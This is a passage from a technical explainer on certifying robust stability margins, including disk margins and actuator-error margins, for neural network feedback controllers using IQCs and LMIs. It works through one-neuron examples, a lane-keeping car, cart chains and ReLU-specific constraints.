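This condition must hold for all values of ζ, w and q that are not all zero. Because q is now a free variable alongside the neuron outputs, the matrix in the LMI gains rows for q and for the filter's state. The solver can also choose the matrix M from a set of valid ones. For the norm-bounded block, this means choosing a multiplier μ for δ²p² − q². As before, another condition keeps the ellipsoid ζ'Pζ ≤ 1 within the range where the local sectors hold.

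Unlike in the proof without uncertainty, V may rise at a single step, since r'Mr can be negative there. The proof therefore adds up the inequality from the start to step N. The sum of the r'Mr terms is nonnegative, and so are the sector terms, so V at step N + 1 is no larger than V at the start. This means the extended state never leaves the ellipsoid, and the same sum shows that it converges to zero.

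Since the filter starts at ψ = 0, the certified starting states satisfy x'Pₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the block of P that corresponds to the plant. This ellipsoid lies inside the robust region of attraction for all Δ that satisfy the IQC. With a filter, it need not be invariant, because x may leave it temporarily as long as ζ stays inside the larger ellipsoid.

The theorem assumes that the equilibrium is at zero, that Δ returns zero for zero input, and that any internal state of Δ starts at zero. It therefore does not cover an actuator that is already vibrating when the analysis begins.

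### From a certificate to a margin

The solver tests one value of δ at a time, so finding the margin takes repeated tests. If the LMI has a solution for an error of 20 percent, the same solution works for 10 percent, because lowering δ only makes the left side more negative. An engineer can therefore use bisection, raising δ when the solver finds a certificate and lowering it when it doesn't. The certified margin is the largest δ with a solution.

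The answer depends on how large a region of starting states it has to cover. In the one-neuron loop with an actuator error, the next state is 1.2x − 0.7w + q, where q comes from a norm-bounded block with input −0.7w. If tanh lies in the local sector [α, 1], the LMI has a solution exactly when

δ < 1 − 2/(7α)

| Starting states | Local sector of tanh | Certified actuator error |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 0.1 | [0.997, 1] | 71% |
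| \|x\| ≤ 1 | [0.762, 1] | 62% |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | [0.482, 1] | 41% |
| \|x\| ≤ 3 | [0.332, 1] | 14% |
| \|x\| ≤ 3.49 | [0.286, 1] | almost 0% |

These figures can't be improved, because an actuator that constantly loses 62 percent of its command moves the outer equilibria in to about ±1, and a state that starts at one of them stays there. Conversely, allowing an actuator error of up to 10 percent shrinks the set of certified starting states from |x| < 3.49 to |x| < 3.14.

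Without a required region, the computed margin would be the 71 percent in the top row, which is the margin of the linearised loop. The LMI can always certify a margin close to this for a tiny region, so a reported margin should come with the region it holds for.

### A car keeping its lane

Yin and colleagues applied the full theorem to a car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 100 kilometres per hour). Its four states are the distance to the lane edge, the heading error relative to the road, and the rates at which these two change. The controller sets the front wheels' steering angle, which saturates at 30 degrees, every 0.02 seconds. It has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and they trained it with policy gradient on roads whose curvature varied at random.

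The analysis assumed a straight road and added a norm-bounded linear error of up to 10 percent to the saturated steering angle. This error covers a wheel angle that is 10 percent too large, or a small lag or vibration in the steering that the model leaves out. The problem was solved twice, with and without the off-by-one constraints on the neurons.

| | Local sectors only | With off-by-one constraints |
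|---|---|---|
| Trace of Pₓ | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of Pₓ⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest first-layer bound with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The determinant is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume, although Yin and colleagues describe it as proportional to the volume. It rises by a factor of 3.4, so the volume rises by a factor of about 1.85. Spread evenly over four dimensions, that would make the ellipsoid about 17 percent longer in each direction, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the increase in the determinant.

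The last row of the table may matter more. A first-layer neuron's sector is [0.87, 1] at a first-layer bound of 0.67 and [0.63, 1] at a bound of 1.4. The off-by-one constraints let the proof succeed with much looser sectors, and so over a wider range of states. Both volumes in the table come from a bound of 0.6, which is close to the limit for sectors alone (0.67) and well below the limit for the refined method (1.4). Searching over the bound, as Yin and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the same work, might have widened the gap between the two volumes.

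They ran the test only at 10 percent, so it proves that this loop's margin against linear steering errors is at least 10 percent in the certified region. Finding the largest provable margin would require a bisection.

### Parameters known to within an interval

An unknown mass or stiffness is a simpler kind of uncertainty than an unknown actuator because it has no dynamics. Often the engineer knows only its lower and upper limits. Zhang and Xu work directly with such limits in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*. They take a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), give each entry of A and B its own interval, and look for one Lyapunov function that works for all matrices within those intervals.

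The original LMI contains products such as A'PA, which are quadratic in the plant's matrices. Zhang and Xu rewrite it as a larger LMI in which A and B appear only linearly. If the larger LMI holds at all the corners, where every entry of A and B is at one of its limits, it holds for every matrix in the interval, because each is a weighted average of the corners.

In the one-neuron loop, the uncertain entry could be the growth factor, which is nominally 1.2. For starting states up to |x| = 1, the corner test succeeds for any interval centred on 1.2 that is narrower than 0.87 to 1.53. When the growth factor is 1.53, the outer equilibria reach ±1, so this limit is also exact.

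Listing every corner can be impractical because a plant with n states and m commands can have as many as 2 to the power n(n + m) of them. That is 64 for two states and one command, and about 8 × 10²⁸ for eight states and four commands. Zhang and Xu avoid the list by bounding the total effect of the uncertain entries with weighted squares, as in the inequality 2ab ≤ γa² + b²/γ. This gives a single LMI with some extra unknowns. They derive three versions of it and prove that if one has a solution, so do the others, so an engineer can use the version that needs the least computation.

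Their first test uses the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues with a linearised pendulum of length 0.5 ± 0.01 metres. The corner test certified an ellipse with an area of 1.561 in 3.0 seconds, and the single LMI that needs the least computation certified one with an area of 1.560 in 0.5 seconds. Because the model is linear, neither result accounts for the difference between θ and sin θ, which the earlier pendulum analysis included.

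The second test is a row of one to four carts joined by springs and dampers. Each cart weighs 1 kilogram, and the stiffness and damping constants can deviate by 5 percent. The controllers are networks with two layers of 8 or 16 tanh neurons that imitate model predictive control.

| Carts | States | Time, single LMI | Time, all corners | Volume, single LMI | Volume, all corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
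| 1 | 2 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.14 s | 2.2 s | 288.2 | 288.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 s | 673 s | 2036 | 2051 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.32 s | over 3 hours | 22473 | unfinished |

With three carts, the single LMI loses 0.7 percent of the volume and runs about 4,000 times faster. But the networks are small, and damped springs settle even without a controller, so the result is little evidence about large networks on unstable plants.

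Both tests also prove more than the engineer needs, which makes the regions smaller than they could be. A pendulum's length affects several entries of A and B together, but the method lets each entry vary independently, so it also covers plants that no length could produce. And because V decreases at every step for every allowed matrix, the guarantee holds even if the parameters jump to new values at each step, which is more than a pendulum of unknown but fixed length requires.

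### When a parameter moves the equilibrium

Zhang and Xu require the network to output zero at the origin, so the origin is an equilibrium whatever the parameters are. Many nonlinear plants have no equilibrium that stays fixed when the parameters change. For example, a constant load of 0.05 per step moves the equilibrium of the one-neuron loop from 0 to about 0.1. If the load is uncertain, so is the equilibrium, and a Lyapunov function centred on zero can't prove convergence to it.

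Talukder and Kumar developed a Lyapunov certificate for nonlinear plants whose equilibrium shifts with bounded parameters. Before training the network, they compute a Lipschitz bound, which is the largest allowed ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in input that caused it. (For the one-neuron controller this ratio is 0.7.) Training must then keep the network below this bound. They also compute a region of starting states from which the loop is safe and stable for all allowed parameters. In *Robust Safety and Stability of Partially Observed Nonlinear Systems With Parametric Variability* (2025), they extend the method to controllers that measure only part of the state and test it on a generator connected to a large power grid.

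A single upper limit on the network's steepness is convenient because it applies to networks of any size, but it discards most of the information that the sector constraints contain about a particular network. Like the global sector, it also allows a controller whose output never changes, so the guarantee holds only if the plant is stable without the network or is stabilised by something else.

### A formula for positive systems

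The margin against parameter changes has an explicit formula for positive systems, which are plants whose state stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative and receives nonnegative inputs. Examples are the water levels in connected tanks and the sizes of animal populations. In continuous time, the off-diagonal entries of a positive system's matrix A must be nonnegative, and such a matrix is called Metzler.

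Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, consider such a plant with a network in the loop and an unknown change DΔE added to A. The nonnegative matrices D and E determine which entries can change. The network's output must lie between Σ₁z and Σ₂z, entry by entry, for every nonnegative input z. If A + BΣ₁C is Metzler and A + BΣ₂C is stable, the largest change that the loop survives is

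r = 1 / ‖E (A + BΣ₂C)⁻¹ D‖

for norms such as the largest row sum. Only the upper sector bound Σ₂ appears, because raising any entry of a Metzler matrix can only bring it closer to instability. The formula takes one matrix inverse, with no semidefinite program and no matrix that grows with the number of neurons.

For example, with two tanks, let A + BΣ₂C have −2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and let D and E be identity matrices. The absolute values in each row of the inverse add up to 1, so r is 1. Adding 1 to both diagonal entries does bring the matrix to the edge of stability, with an eigenvalue of zero.

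The assumptions exclude many systems. With position and velocity as the states, the restoring force that a stable mass on a spring needs makes an off-diagonal entry negative, which the assumptions don't allow. The stabilised pendulum fails the condition for this reason. Stability is also global here, so the sector bound has to hold for every input. With tanh neurons, this again rules out any plant that is unstable without control.

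### How far the loop strays from a trusted one

A stable loop can still behave badly, for example by swinging far to one side before it settles. Zenati and colleagues therefore compare the uncertain loop with a reference loop made of the nominal plant and a controller that engineers already trust. Both loops start from the same state, so the difference between them starts at zero.

With y as the output of the uncertain loop and ŷ as that of the reference, they bound the ratio

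‖y − ŷ‖₂ / √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²)

where the norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the signal's squared size added up over time. The ratio is 0 if the two outputs agree. It is about 0.1 if one is 15 percent larger than the other throughout, and can't exceed 1.41, so a bound has to be well below that to be informative. A companion ratio has the largest momentary difference on top instead.

To find the bounds, the proof splits the gap between the two controllers' commands into two parts. The first is the mismatch between the network and the trusted controller on the reference output, which designers can measure in advance. The second is the network's reaction to the difference between y and ŷ. By the mean value theorem, this reaction equals the difference multiplied by slopes of the network at some points between the two outputs. These points are unknown, so the proof treats the slopes as varying parameters.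 IQCs describe the uncertain plant, and a Lyapunov argument then limits how much the loop can amplify the mismatch. The method requires signals that die out over time and a differentiable network, a condition ReLU fails at its kink.

They applied it to a one-joint robot arm and a guidance problem based on the Apollo lunar lander. Zenati (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems*, argues that existing verification methods typically prove that the state stays in a set, or remains bounded, without measuring how far performance deviates from a reference. The deviation bound is not itself a stability margin, but an engineer could derive a related margin from it by choosing the largest acceptable deviation and increasing the uncertainty assumed for the plant until the bound exceeds that deviation.

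## How is a disk margin computed for a neural network controller?

Engineers state margin requirements for aircraft and many other machines in decibels of gain and degrees of phase. A norm-bounded actuator error covers changes in both gain and phase, but a certified error of 10 percent doesn't directly convert to decibels or degrees. The disk margin is a single number, α, that measures how much gain and phase can vary together, and short formulas convert it to decibels and degrees. Seiler and colleagues define it for linear loops, and Junnarkar and colleagues compute it for loops with a neural network.

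### Why separate margins can mislead

Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example of misleading gain and phase margins, a linear loop that tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 or phase shifts of up to 45 degrees when only one of the two varies. Their published transfer function implies that a gain 9 percent too high, combined with a lag of about 5 degrees, would bring the loop to the edge of instability.

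The loop's response at each frequency is a complex number L, whose size is the gain around the loop and whose angle is the phase. The loop is at the edge of instability if L equals −1 at some frequency, because an oscillation at that frequency then sustains itself. The gain margin is how much L's size alone can change before L reaches −1, and the phase margin is how much its angle alone can change. In the example, L comes within 0.12 of −1 at 2.3 radians per second, where neither margin is measured.

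Hand-designed controllers rarely had this problem because they had too few adjustable parameters to produce it. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Training a neural network is that kind of optimisation, so there is even more reason to check gain and phase together.

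### The disk

The disk margin multiplies the loop's response by a complex factor f, which changes gain and phase at once. The allowed factors form the set D(α, σ):

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), for all complex δ with |δ| < α

When δ is zero, f is 1 and the plant matches its model. As δ varies within its circle of radius α, f covers a disk around 1. The skew σ shifts this disk towards gain increases if positive and towards decreases if negative. For a chosen σ, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk.

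A pure gain change corresponds to a real δ, and the extreme cases are δ = −α and δ = α. This gives the gain interval

γmin = (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ)), γmax = (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ))

With σ = 0, the interval runs from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α), so the gain can rise or fall by the same factor. The phase bound is also simple in this case. Solving for δ gives δ = 2(f − 1)/(f + 1). If f is a pure phase shift by an angle φ, the fraction (f − 1)/(f + 1) equals j tan(φ/2), so the size of δ is 2 tan(φ/2). The disk therefore contains every phase shift smaller than

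φ = 2 arctan(α/2)

For example, α = 0.353 guarantees a gain margin of about 3 decibels and a phase margin of 20 degrees. A common rule of thumb is a gain margin of 6 decibels, which requires α = 0.67, and a phase margin of 45 degrees, which requires α = 0.83.

For a linear loop, α itself takes one more line of algebra. The loop reaches the edge of instability when fL = −1, and with σ = 0 this happens when δ = 2(1 + L)/(1 − L). The disk margin is the smallest size of this δ over all frequencies:

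α = min 2|1 + L| / |1 − L|

Seiler and colleagues apply the general version of this formula to their loop with a controller gain of 25, which has a classical gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees. The disk margin is 0.46, which guarantees stability only for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 or phase shifts up to 25.8 degrees, but also covers combinations of gain and phase changes. The calculation also yields the perturbation that destabilises the loop, which raises the gain by 23 percent and adds 23 degrees of lag. An engineer can build this perturbation as a single-state filter and insert it into a detailed nonlinear simulation.

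This method doesn't work directly for a neural network, because the formula needs a linear L. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) says the disk margin's main practical limit is that it relies on a linear model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) makes the same point about a related margin, which an engineer can't evaluate by replacing the linear controller with a neural network.

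### The disk as an unknown block

Junnarkar and colleagues get around this by turning the disk into an unknown block at the plant's input. Let ũ be the command that the network sends and u the command that the plant receives. The block Δ takes a signal p and returns a signal q:

u = p + ½(1 − σ)q, p = ũ + ½(1 + σ)q, q = Δp

If Δ multiplies its input by δ, these equations give u = fũ, with the same f as in the disk. (Their printed transfer function has a plus sign in the denominator, but their block diagram gives the minus sign used here. With a plus sign and σ = 0, the numerator and denominator would cancel, leaving no perturbation.) Substituting the second equation into the first gives u = ũ + q, so the plant receives the network's command plus an unknown error.

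They then let Δ be any block that amplifies signals by less than α, including nonlinear and time-varying blocks, which makes the guarantee stronger than the original one. With a linear controller and a single command, allowing these extra blocks does not reduce the margin, because the worst perturbation is a linear filter. The proof uses the same norm bound for the block as for an actuator error, but with an integral of α²p² − q² instead of the sum.

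A network with several commands gets one block per command, and the blocks can vary independently. Seiler and colleagues show why this matters with a model of a spinning satellite. If only one of its two inputs is perturbed, the loop tolerates any positive gain and phase shifts of up to 90 degrees, but a gain of 0.9 at one input and 1.1 at the other destabilises it. The disk margin for both inputs together is 0.0997, which corresponds to gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105.

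### One LMI for the plant, the network and the disk

The method models the network as a linear system connected to its activation functions, much as the proofs without a disk do. But here the linear system can have its own state, so the method also covers controllers with memory. A feed-forward network is the special case without a state. The network has no biases, as in the pendulum experiment.

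Let x contain the states of both the plant and the controller, and let v and w be the inputs and outputs of the activation functions. Lemma 3.1 of Junnarkar and colleagues works in continuous time and uses the Lyapunov function V = x'Xx, where X is a positive definite matrix. Written out as a quadratic expression, its condition is

dV/dt + Σ μᵢ(α²pᵢ² − qᵢ²) + 2 Σ λⱼwⱼ(vⱼ − wⱼ) ≤ 0

for all values of x, q and w. The first sum has one multiplier μ for each command, and the second has one multiplier λ for each neuron. The term wⱼ(vⱼ − wⱼ) is the global sector [0, 1]. Since dV/dt, p and v are linear or quadratic in x, q and w, the condition is an LMI in X and the multipliers.

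If the LMI has a solution, the controller has a disk margin of α. The proof uses a lemma from *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) and works like the proof for uncertain plants, with integrals in place of sums. It shows that V never exceeds its starting value. This proves only that the state stays bounded and remains close to the equilibrium if it starts close. Proving that the state also converges requires a strict inequality.

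The LMI stays quite small for the networks in their experiments. For example, a plant with two states and a controller with two states, 16 neurons and one command give a matrix with 21 rows and 27 unknowns. For larger networks, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) derives a reduced test whose matrix sizes depend only on the widths of the last two layers. This test also covers unmodelled dynamics, but it proves a different property, that any two trajectories converge towards each other.

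### Bisection on α

The LMI contains the product of α² and μ, so it is linear only if α is fixed. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest finding the largest certifiable α by bisection, as for the actuator error.

With σ = 0, the search can start with α between 0 and 2. At α = 2 the disk becomes a half-plane that contains every factor with a positive real part, and the LMI can't certify any larger α. Each semidefinite program halves the range, so 11 of them locate the certified margin to within 0.001.

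Other margins may not have such a convenient upper limit. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) uses bisection to find how far the gain of a loop with a ReLU nonlinearity can be scaled up. The search starts with the range 0 to 400 and stops when the error is about a thousandth, which requires solving at most 19 semidefinite programs.

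A failed LMI is less informative than the linear formula, which produces a perturbation that destabilises the loop. The bisection only finds the disk size at which the stability proof fails.

### The linear part has to stabilise the plant

Lemma 3.1 uses the global sector, so it covers every starting state. The global sector was useless for an unstable plant in the earlier proof, but here the controller may contain a linear path that bypasses the neurons and can stabilise the plant. Setting w to zero removes every neuron from the condition and leaves the disk margin test for the plant with only the linear part of the controller. So the linear part must stabilise the plant by itself, and the certified margin of the whole controller can't exceed the margin of the linear part. An ordinary feed-forward network has no linear path around its neurons, so Lemma 3.1 can't certify it on an unstable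 plant.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses the same structure to prove global stability in discrete time. Its controller adds a linear gain K to the network's output, so the plant's matrix A appears in the LMI as A + BKC, where B and C describe the plant's input and measurement.

The one-neuron controller u = −0.7 tanh(x) has no linear part, and the global test fails for it. Suppose we replace it with

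u = −0.4x − 0.3 tanh(x)

The two controllers are nearly identical near zero. But if the neuron in the new one outputs zero, the next state is 0.8x and the loop is still stable. The discrete-time version of the LMI certifies α = 0.66 for every starting state, which allows gain factors from 0.50 to 1.99. The linear part alone has a disk margin of 0.67, so adding the neuron lowers the certified margin by only about 0.01.

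Such a guarantee will seldom hold for all states of a real machine. Its actuators saturate, and no bounded command can bring an unstable linear plant back from arbitrarily far away. The plant's nonlinearities may also satisfy their constraints only on an interval. For instance, the pendulum model in the work on dissipativity guarantees uses a sector for sin θ that holds only up to half a turn from upright.

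### The one-neuron loop with local sectors

For the original controller, u = −0.7 tanh(x), we need local sectors. The loop runs in discrete time, so the change in V from one step to the next replaces dV/dt. With σ = 0, the loop with the unknown block is

x(k+1) = 1.2x − 0.7sx + q, p = −0.7sx + ½q

where s = tanh(x)/x is the neuron's effective slope. For |x| up to 1, s lies between 0.762 and 1. With V = x², the condition is that

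x(k+1)² − x² + μ(α²p² − q²)

is negative for all x and q (other than both being zero) and for every slope in this range. For any given x and q, the expression is a convex function of s, so its largest value is at one of the two ends. We therefore only have to check two symmetric two-by-two matrices, one for each extreme slope, with the same V and the same μ. Here they are for α = 0.8 and μ = 2:

| Entry of the matrix | Formula | s = 1 | s = 0.762 |
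|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1.2 − 0.7s)² − 1 + 0.49μα²s² | −0.123 | −0.191 |
| Off the diagonal | 1.2 − 0.7s − 0.35μα²s | 0.052 | 0.326 |
| Bottom right | 1 − μ + 0.25μα² | −0.680 | −0.680 |
| Determinant | | 0.081 | 0.024 |

A symmetric two-by-two matrix is negative definite if its top left entry is negative and its determinant is positive. Both matrices meet these conditions, so the loop has a disk margin of at least 0.8 for these starting states. At α = 0.9 no μ works for both slopes, and bisection ends at 0.887. Summing the inequality over time shows that |x| never exceeds its starting value, so the sectors stay valid.

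The proof needs one μ for the whole trajectory because the slope changes as the state moves, while the constraint on the unknown block holds only for the sum over time. If each slope could have its own V and μ, the result would be slightly higher, at 0.91.

Repeating the calculation for other regions gives the following margins:

| Starting states | Effective slope of tanh | Certified α | Gain factors | Phase |
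|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (linearised loop) | 1 | 1.03 | 0.32 to 3.14 | 55° |
| \|x\| ≤ 1 | 0.762 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.39 to 2.59 | 48° |
| \|x\| ≤ 2 | 0.482 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 to 1.69 | 29° |
| \|x\| ≤ 3 | 0.332 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.86 to 1.16 | 8.5° |

The first row matches the linear formula, whose minimum is at the fastest oscillation, where the state changes sign at every step. All four rows describe the same controller, so phase margins of 55 degrees and 8.5 degrees can both be correct, and neither means much unless its region is also reported.

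The size of the region also depends on the method of proof. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) sets the uncertainty at a pendulum's input to 0.25, which includes gain factors from 0.75 to 1.25, and compares the regions certified by two methods. An LMI certified an area of 0.80 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. A neural network verifier, which computes bounds on functions that contain networks, certified an area of 6.0 before any further training.

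### The choice of skew

For |x| up to 3, the lower gain limit of 0.86 is exact, because a constant gain of 0.86 moves the outer equilibria in to ±3. The upper limit of 1.16 is far lower than necessary, since the loop would tolerate a constant gain of up to 3.14 from any of these states. A disk with σ = 0 must let the gain rise and fall by the same factor, so the lower limit also restricts the upper one.

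A positive skew suits this loop better. With σ = 5, the same two-matrix test certifies gain factors from 0.86 to 1.79. Seiler and colleagues recommend σ = 0 if little is known about how the gain varies, and a positive σ if the gain can rise by a larger factor than it can fall. A saturating neuron leaves less room for the gain to fall far from the equilibrium, so the lower limit is the critical one here. However, the wider upper range doesn't help an engineer who expects the actuator to lose strength.

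### What the phase figure leaves out

In a linear loop, a phase margin converts directly into a tolerable delay. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) makes this conversion for safety filters, which override a controller's command when it would lead to an unsafe state. Pure phase shifts lie on an arc of the unit circle, which is awkward to express in a linear matrix inequality (LMI), so the paper encloses the arc in a disk. A delay is acceptable if the phase lag it adds stays below the certified phase at every frequency where the loop's gain is 1.

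This shortcut doesn't work with the figures for the neural loop, because the LMI requires the perturbation to stay inside the disk at every frequency, and the lag from a delay grows with frequency. In the one-neuron loop, a one-step delay shifts the phase of the fastest oscillation by 180 degrees, which lies outside every disk with σ = 0. So even the 55 degrees near zero don't cover a one-step delay, although the loop does remain stable under one there. Proving that stability requires the filtered constraint for delays.

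A single disk is also a poor fit for model errors that grow with frequency. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard drives that match a simple model at low frequencies but scatter widely in gain and phase at higher ones. A disk that covers the scatter would be needlessly large at low frequencies.

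## How far does the certified margin fall short of the true one?

A stability certificate always covers more loops than the one the engineer has built. Yin and colleagues model the system as a known linear part plus inequalities, and they say this model "covers" the real system's behaviour. Any extra behaviour it covers can only lower the certified margin. The extra behaviour arises because the method replaces the activation functions with inequalities and a nonlinear plant with a linear model that has an uncertain block. The quadratic Lyapunov function is a further simplification, which limits the shape of the region that the proof can certify.

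### Opening a gap in the one-neuron loop

The certified region of the one-neuron loop was its exact region of attraction, but a small change is enough to open a gap. Suppose an engineer writes the same controller with two neurons:

u = −1.4 tanh(x) + 0.7 tanh(x)

The loop behaves exactly as before, but the sector bounds let each neuron take any slope between α and 1 independently of the other. In the worst case, the helpful neuron has slope α and the harmful one has slope 1, which makes the next state (1.9 − 1.4α)x. The state then shrinks only if α exceeds 0.643, and the effective slope of tanh stays that high only up to |x| = 1.37.

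Adding a constant load of 0.05 per step to the one-neuron example shows the second gap. The equilibrium moves to about 0.1, and the region of attraction now runs from −3.75 to 3.24. A quadratic Lyapunov function has level sets that are symmetric around the equilibrium, so the region it certifies must extend equally far on both sides. Even with a perfect description of tanh, it certifies only the states from −3.04 to 3.24.

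The third gap appears if the plant's own growth levels off, as gravity's pull on a pendulum does:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.2 sin(x(k)) − 0.7 tanh(x(k))

The growth term is now at most 0.2, and the loop returns to zero from every starting state. But a sector bound for the sine has to include slope 1, its slope at the origin. The proof therefore has to cover a plant that keeps growing by 20 percent per step, so it again holds only up to 3.49.

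| Simplification | Certified starting states | True region of attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities for the two neurons | \|x\| < 1.37 | \|x\| < 3.49 |
| Quadratic Lyapunov function, with load | −3.04 to 3.24 | −3.75 to 3.24 |
| Linear plant plus a sector for the sine | \|x\| < 3.49 | all states |

### Bounding the margin from above

In practice nobody knows the true limit in the last column, but a simulation that diverges can give an upper bound, as with the F/A-18. In the two-neuron version, a simulation from x = 3.5 diverges, so the limit must lie between 1.37 and 3.5. A better proof might therefore more than double the certified region.

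Looking for such failures is called falsification. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) does this with two nested searches. The outer search generates deviations from the nominal system. For each deviation, the inner search looks for the run that comes closest to violating a requirement, or violates it most badly. The outer search scores each deviation by its size and whether it caused a violation, favoring small deviations that did, and uses the scores to choose the next candidates. The smallest deviation found to cause a violation is the upper bound on the true margin.

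Searching for a deviation that causes a failure works on black-box simulators because it only requires simulation runs. The resulting upper bound on the margin may be too high, because the search can miss a smaller deviation that also causes a failure. The bound also applies to the requirement being tested, which may be stricter than stability. For example, a cart in a stable loop can still violate a position limit if it leaves its track before returning.

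The LMI itself can sometimes supply a counterexample. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) uses the dual LMI, which has a solution exactly when the original has none. If the dual solution meets a certain rank condition, it yields a nonlinearity in the assumed class and a nonzero equilibrium at which the loop can remain. If it doesn't, we still don't know whether the class contains a destabilizing nonlinearity. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (2024) derives similar duals, including one for odd functions such as tanh.

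A nonlinearity found this way may not match the engineer's network, but it can suggest a constraint to add. In the two-neuron example, the nonlinearity has slope 0.64 in one neuron and 1 in the other, a combination that two tanh neurons with the same input can't produce.

Papers on neural network controllers usually report only the certified margin. Two published examples below contain enough numbers to calculate the true margin by hand.

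### Comparing neurons with each other and with their past

The missing constraint compares the two neurons. Because both apply the same function and its slope lies between 0 and 1,

(w₁ − w₂) · ((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0

where v₁ and v₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ the outputs. In the example the inputs are equal, so the left side is −(w₁ − w₂)², and this can be nonnegative only if the outputs are equal too. With a large enough multiplier on this constraint, the certified region grows from 1.37 back to 3.49.

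Zames–Falb multipliers extend the comparison over time. They rest on the fact that both w and v − w rise with v if the slope is between 0 and 1. Suppose that v is 3 at one step and 8 at another, and that w is 2 and 5. Multiplying w by v − w at the same step and adding up gives 2·1 + 5·3 = 17. Swapping the steps gives 2·3 + 5·1 = 11. Matching each value with its own step always gives the largest sum, so

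Σ w(k)(v(k) − w(k)) ≥ Σ w(k)(v(k−i) − w(k−i))

for any shift i, and also for weighted averages over many shifts, including shifts into the future. The off-by-one constraint that Yin and colleagues used for the car is the case i = 1.

*On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) calls these multipliers the most general time-invariant class known for fixed monotone functions, and shows that the constraints characterise monotonicity completely. There is therefore little more to gain from monotonicity alone, and further progress has to come from properties of particular activation functions. ReLU has several useful ones.

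### What ReLU adds

For a ReLU neuron with input v and output w, both w and w − v are nonnegative, and at least one of them is zero. Therefore w(w − v) = 0, whereas a sector bound implies only that this product is at most zero. In a layer of ReLU neurons, the product of any two of these quantities is also nonnegative, even if they come from different neurons.

These products can certify a ReLU network without biases on an unstable plant, which sector bounds alone could not. Take the plant from the one-neuron loop with the controller

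u = −0.7(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ = ReLU(x) and w₂ = ReLU(−x)

which is just u = −0.7x. Adding the two nonnegative products w₁w₂ and (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x), and subtracting w₁(w₁ − x) and w₂(w₂ + x), which are both zero, gives exactly −(w₁ − w₂ − x)². This can be nonnegative only if w₁ − w₂ = x, so the proof recovers the true command. With a small amount of the ordinary sector bounds on top, V = x² decreases for every starting state.

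In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace these constraints to several earlier works, including a 2023 paper by Richardson, Turner and Gunn that strengthened the circle and Popov criteria, two classical stability tests, for ReLU networks. Vahedi Noori's group has also derived a complete set, which bounds a ReLU layer as tightly as quadratic inequalities can. Even so, no such constraint can distinguish ReLU from the function that passes negative inputs and blocks positive ones, because a quadratic expression doesn't change when all its signals change sign.

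Their March 2026 paper multiplies the same quantities across time steps, for example one neuron's output now and another's output two steps ago. These products are nonnegative at every step, so their sums are too, which gives a hard IQC. This IQC includes the Zames–Falb constraints for a layer of identical neurons as a special case.

The test case is a small recurrent network, a loop with two ReLU neurons, two disturbance inputs and one output. The figures are upper bounds on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances, so lower is better. N is the number of past steps the constraints use. The "static" rows come from treating N + 1 steps as one large step and applying constraints without memory.

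| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in [0, 1], static | 14.22 | 8.91 | 6.47 | 3.31 |
| Slope in [0, 1], dynamic (Zames–Falb) | 14.22 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| ReLU, static | 4.02 | 3.76 | 3.41 | 2.36 |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.02 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.14 |

In this example, adding memory improves the bound more than adding ReLU constraints does. Including one past step lowers the general bound from 14.22 to 1.79, while ReLU constraints without memory lower it only to 4.02. With more past steps, the general bound stops improving at 1.70, but the bound with ReLU constraints falls to 1.14.

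An amplification bound γ gives a stability margin of 1/γ. If an unknown block feeds the output back into the disturbance inputs, the loop is stable as long as the block amplifies by less than this margin. The certified margin of this one loop therefore ranges from 0.07 to 0.88, depending only on the constraints used.

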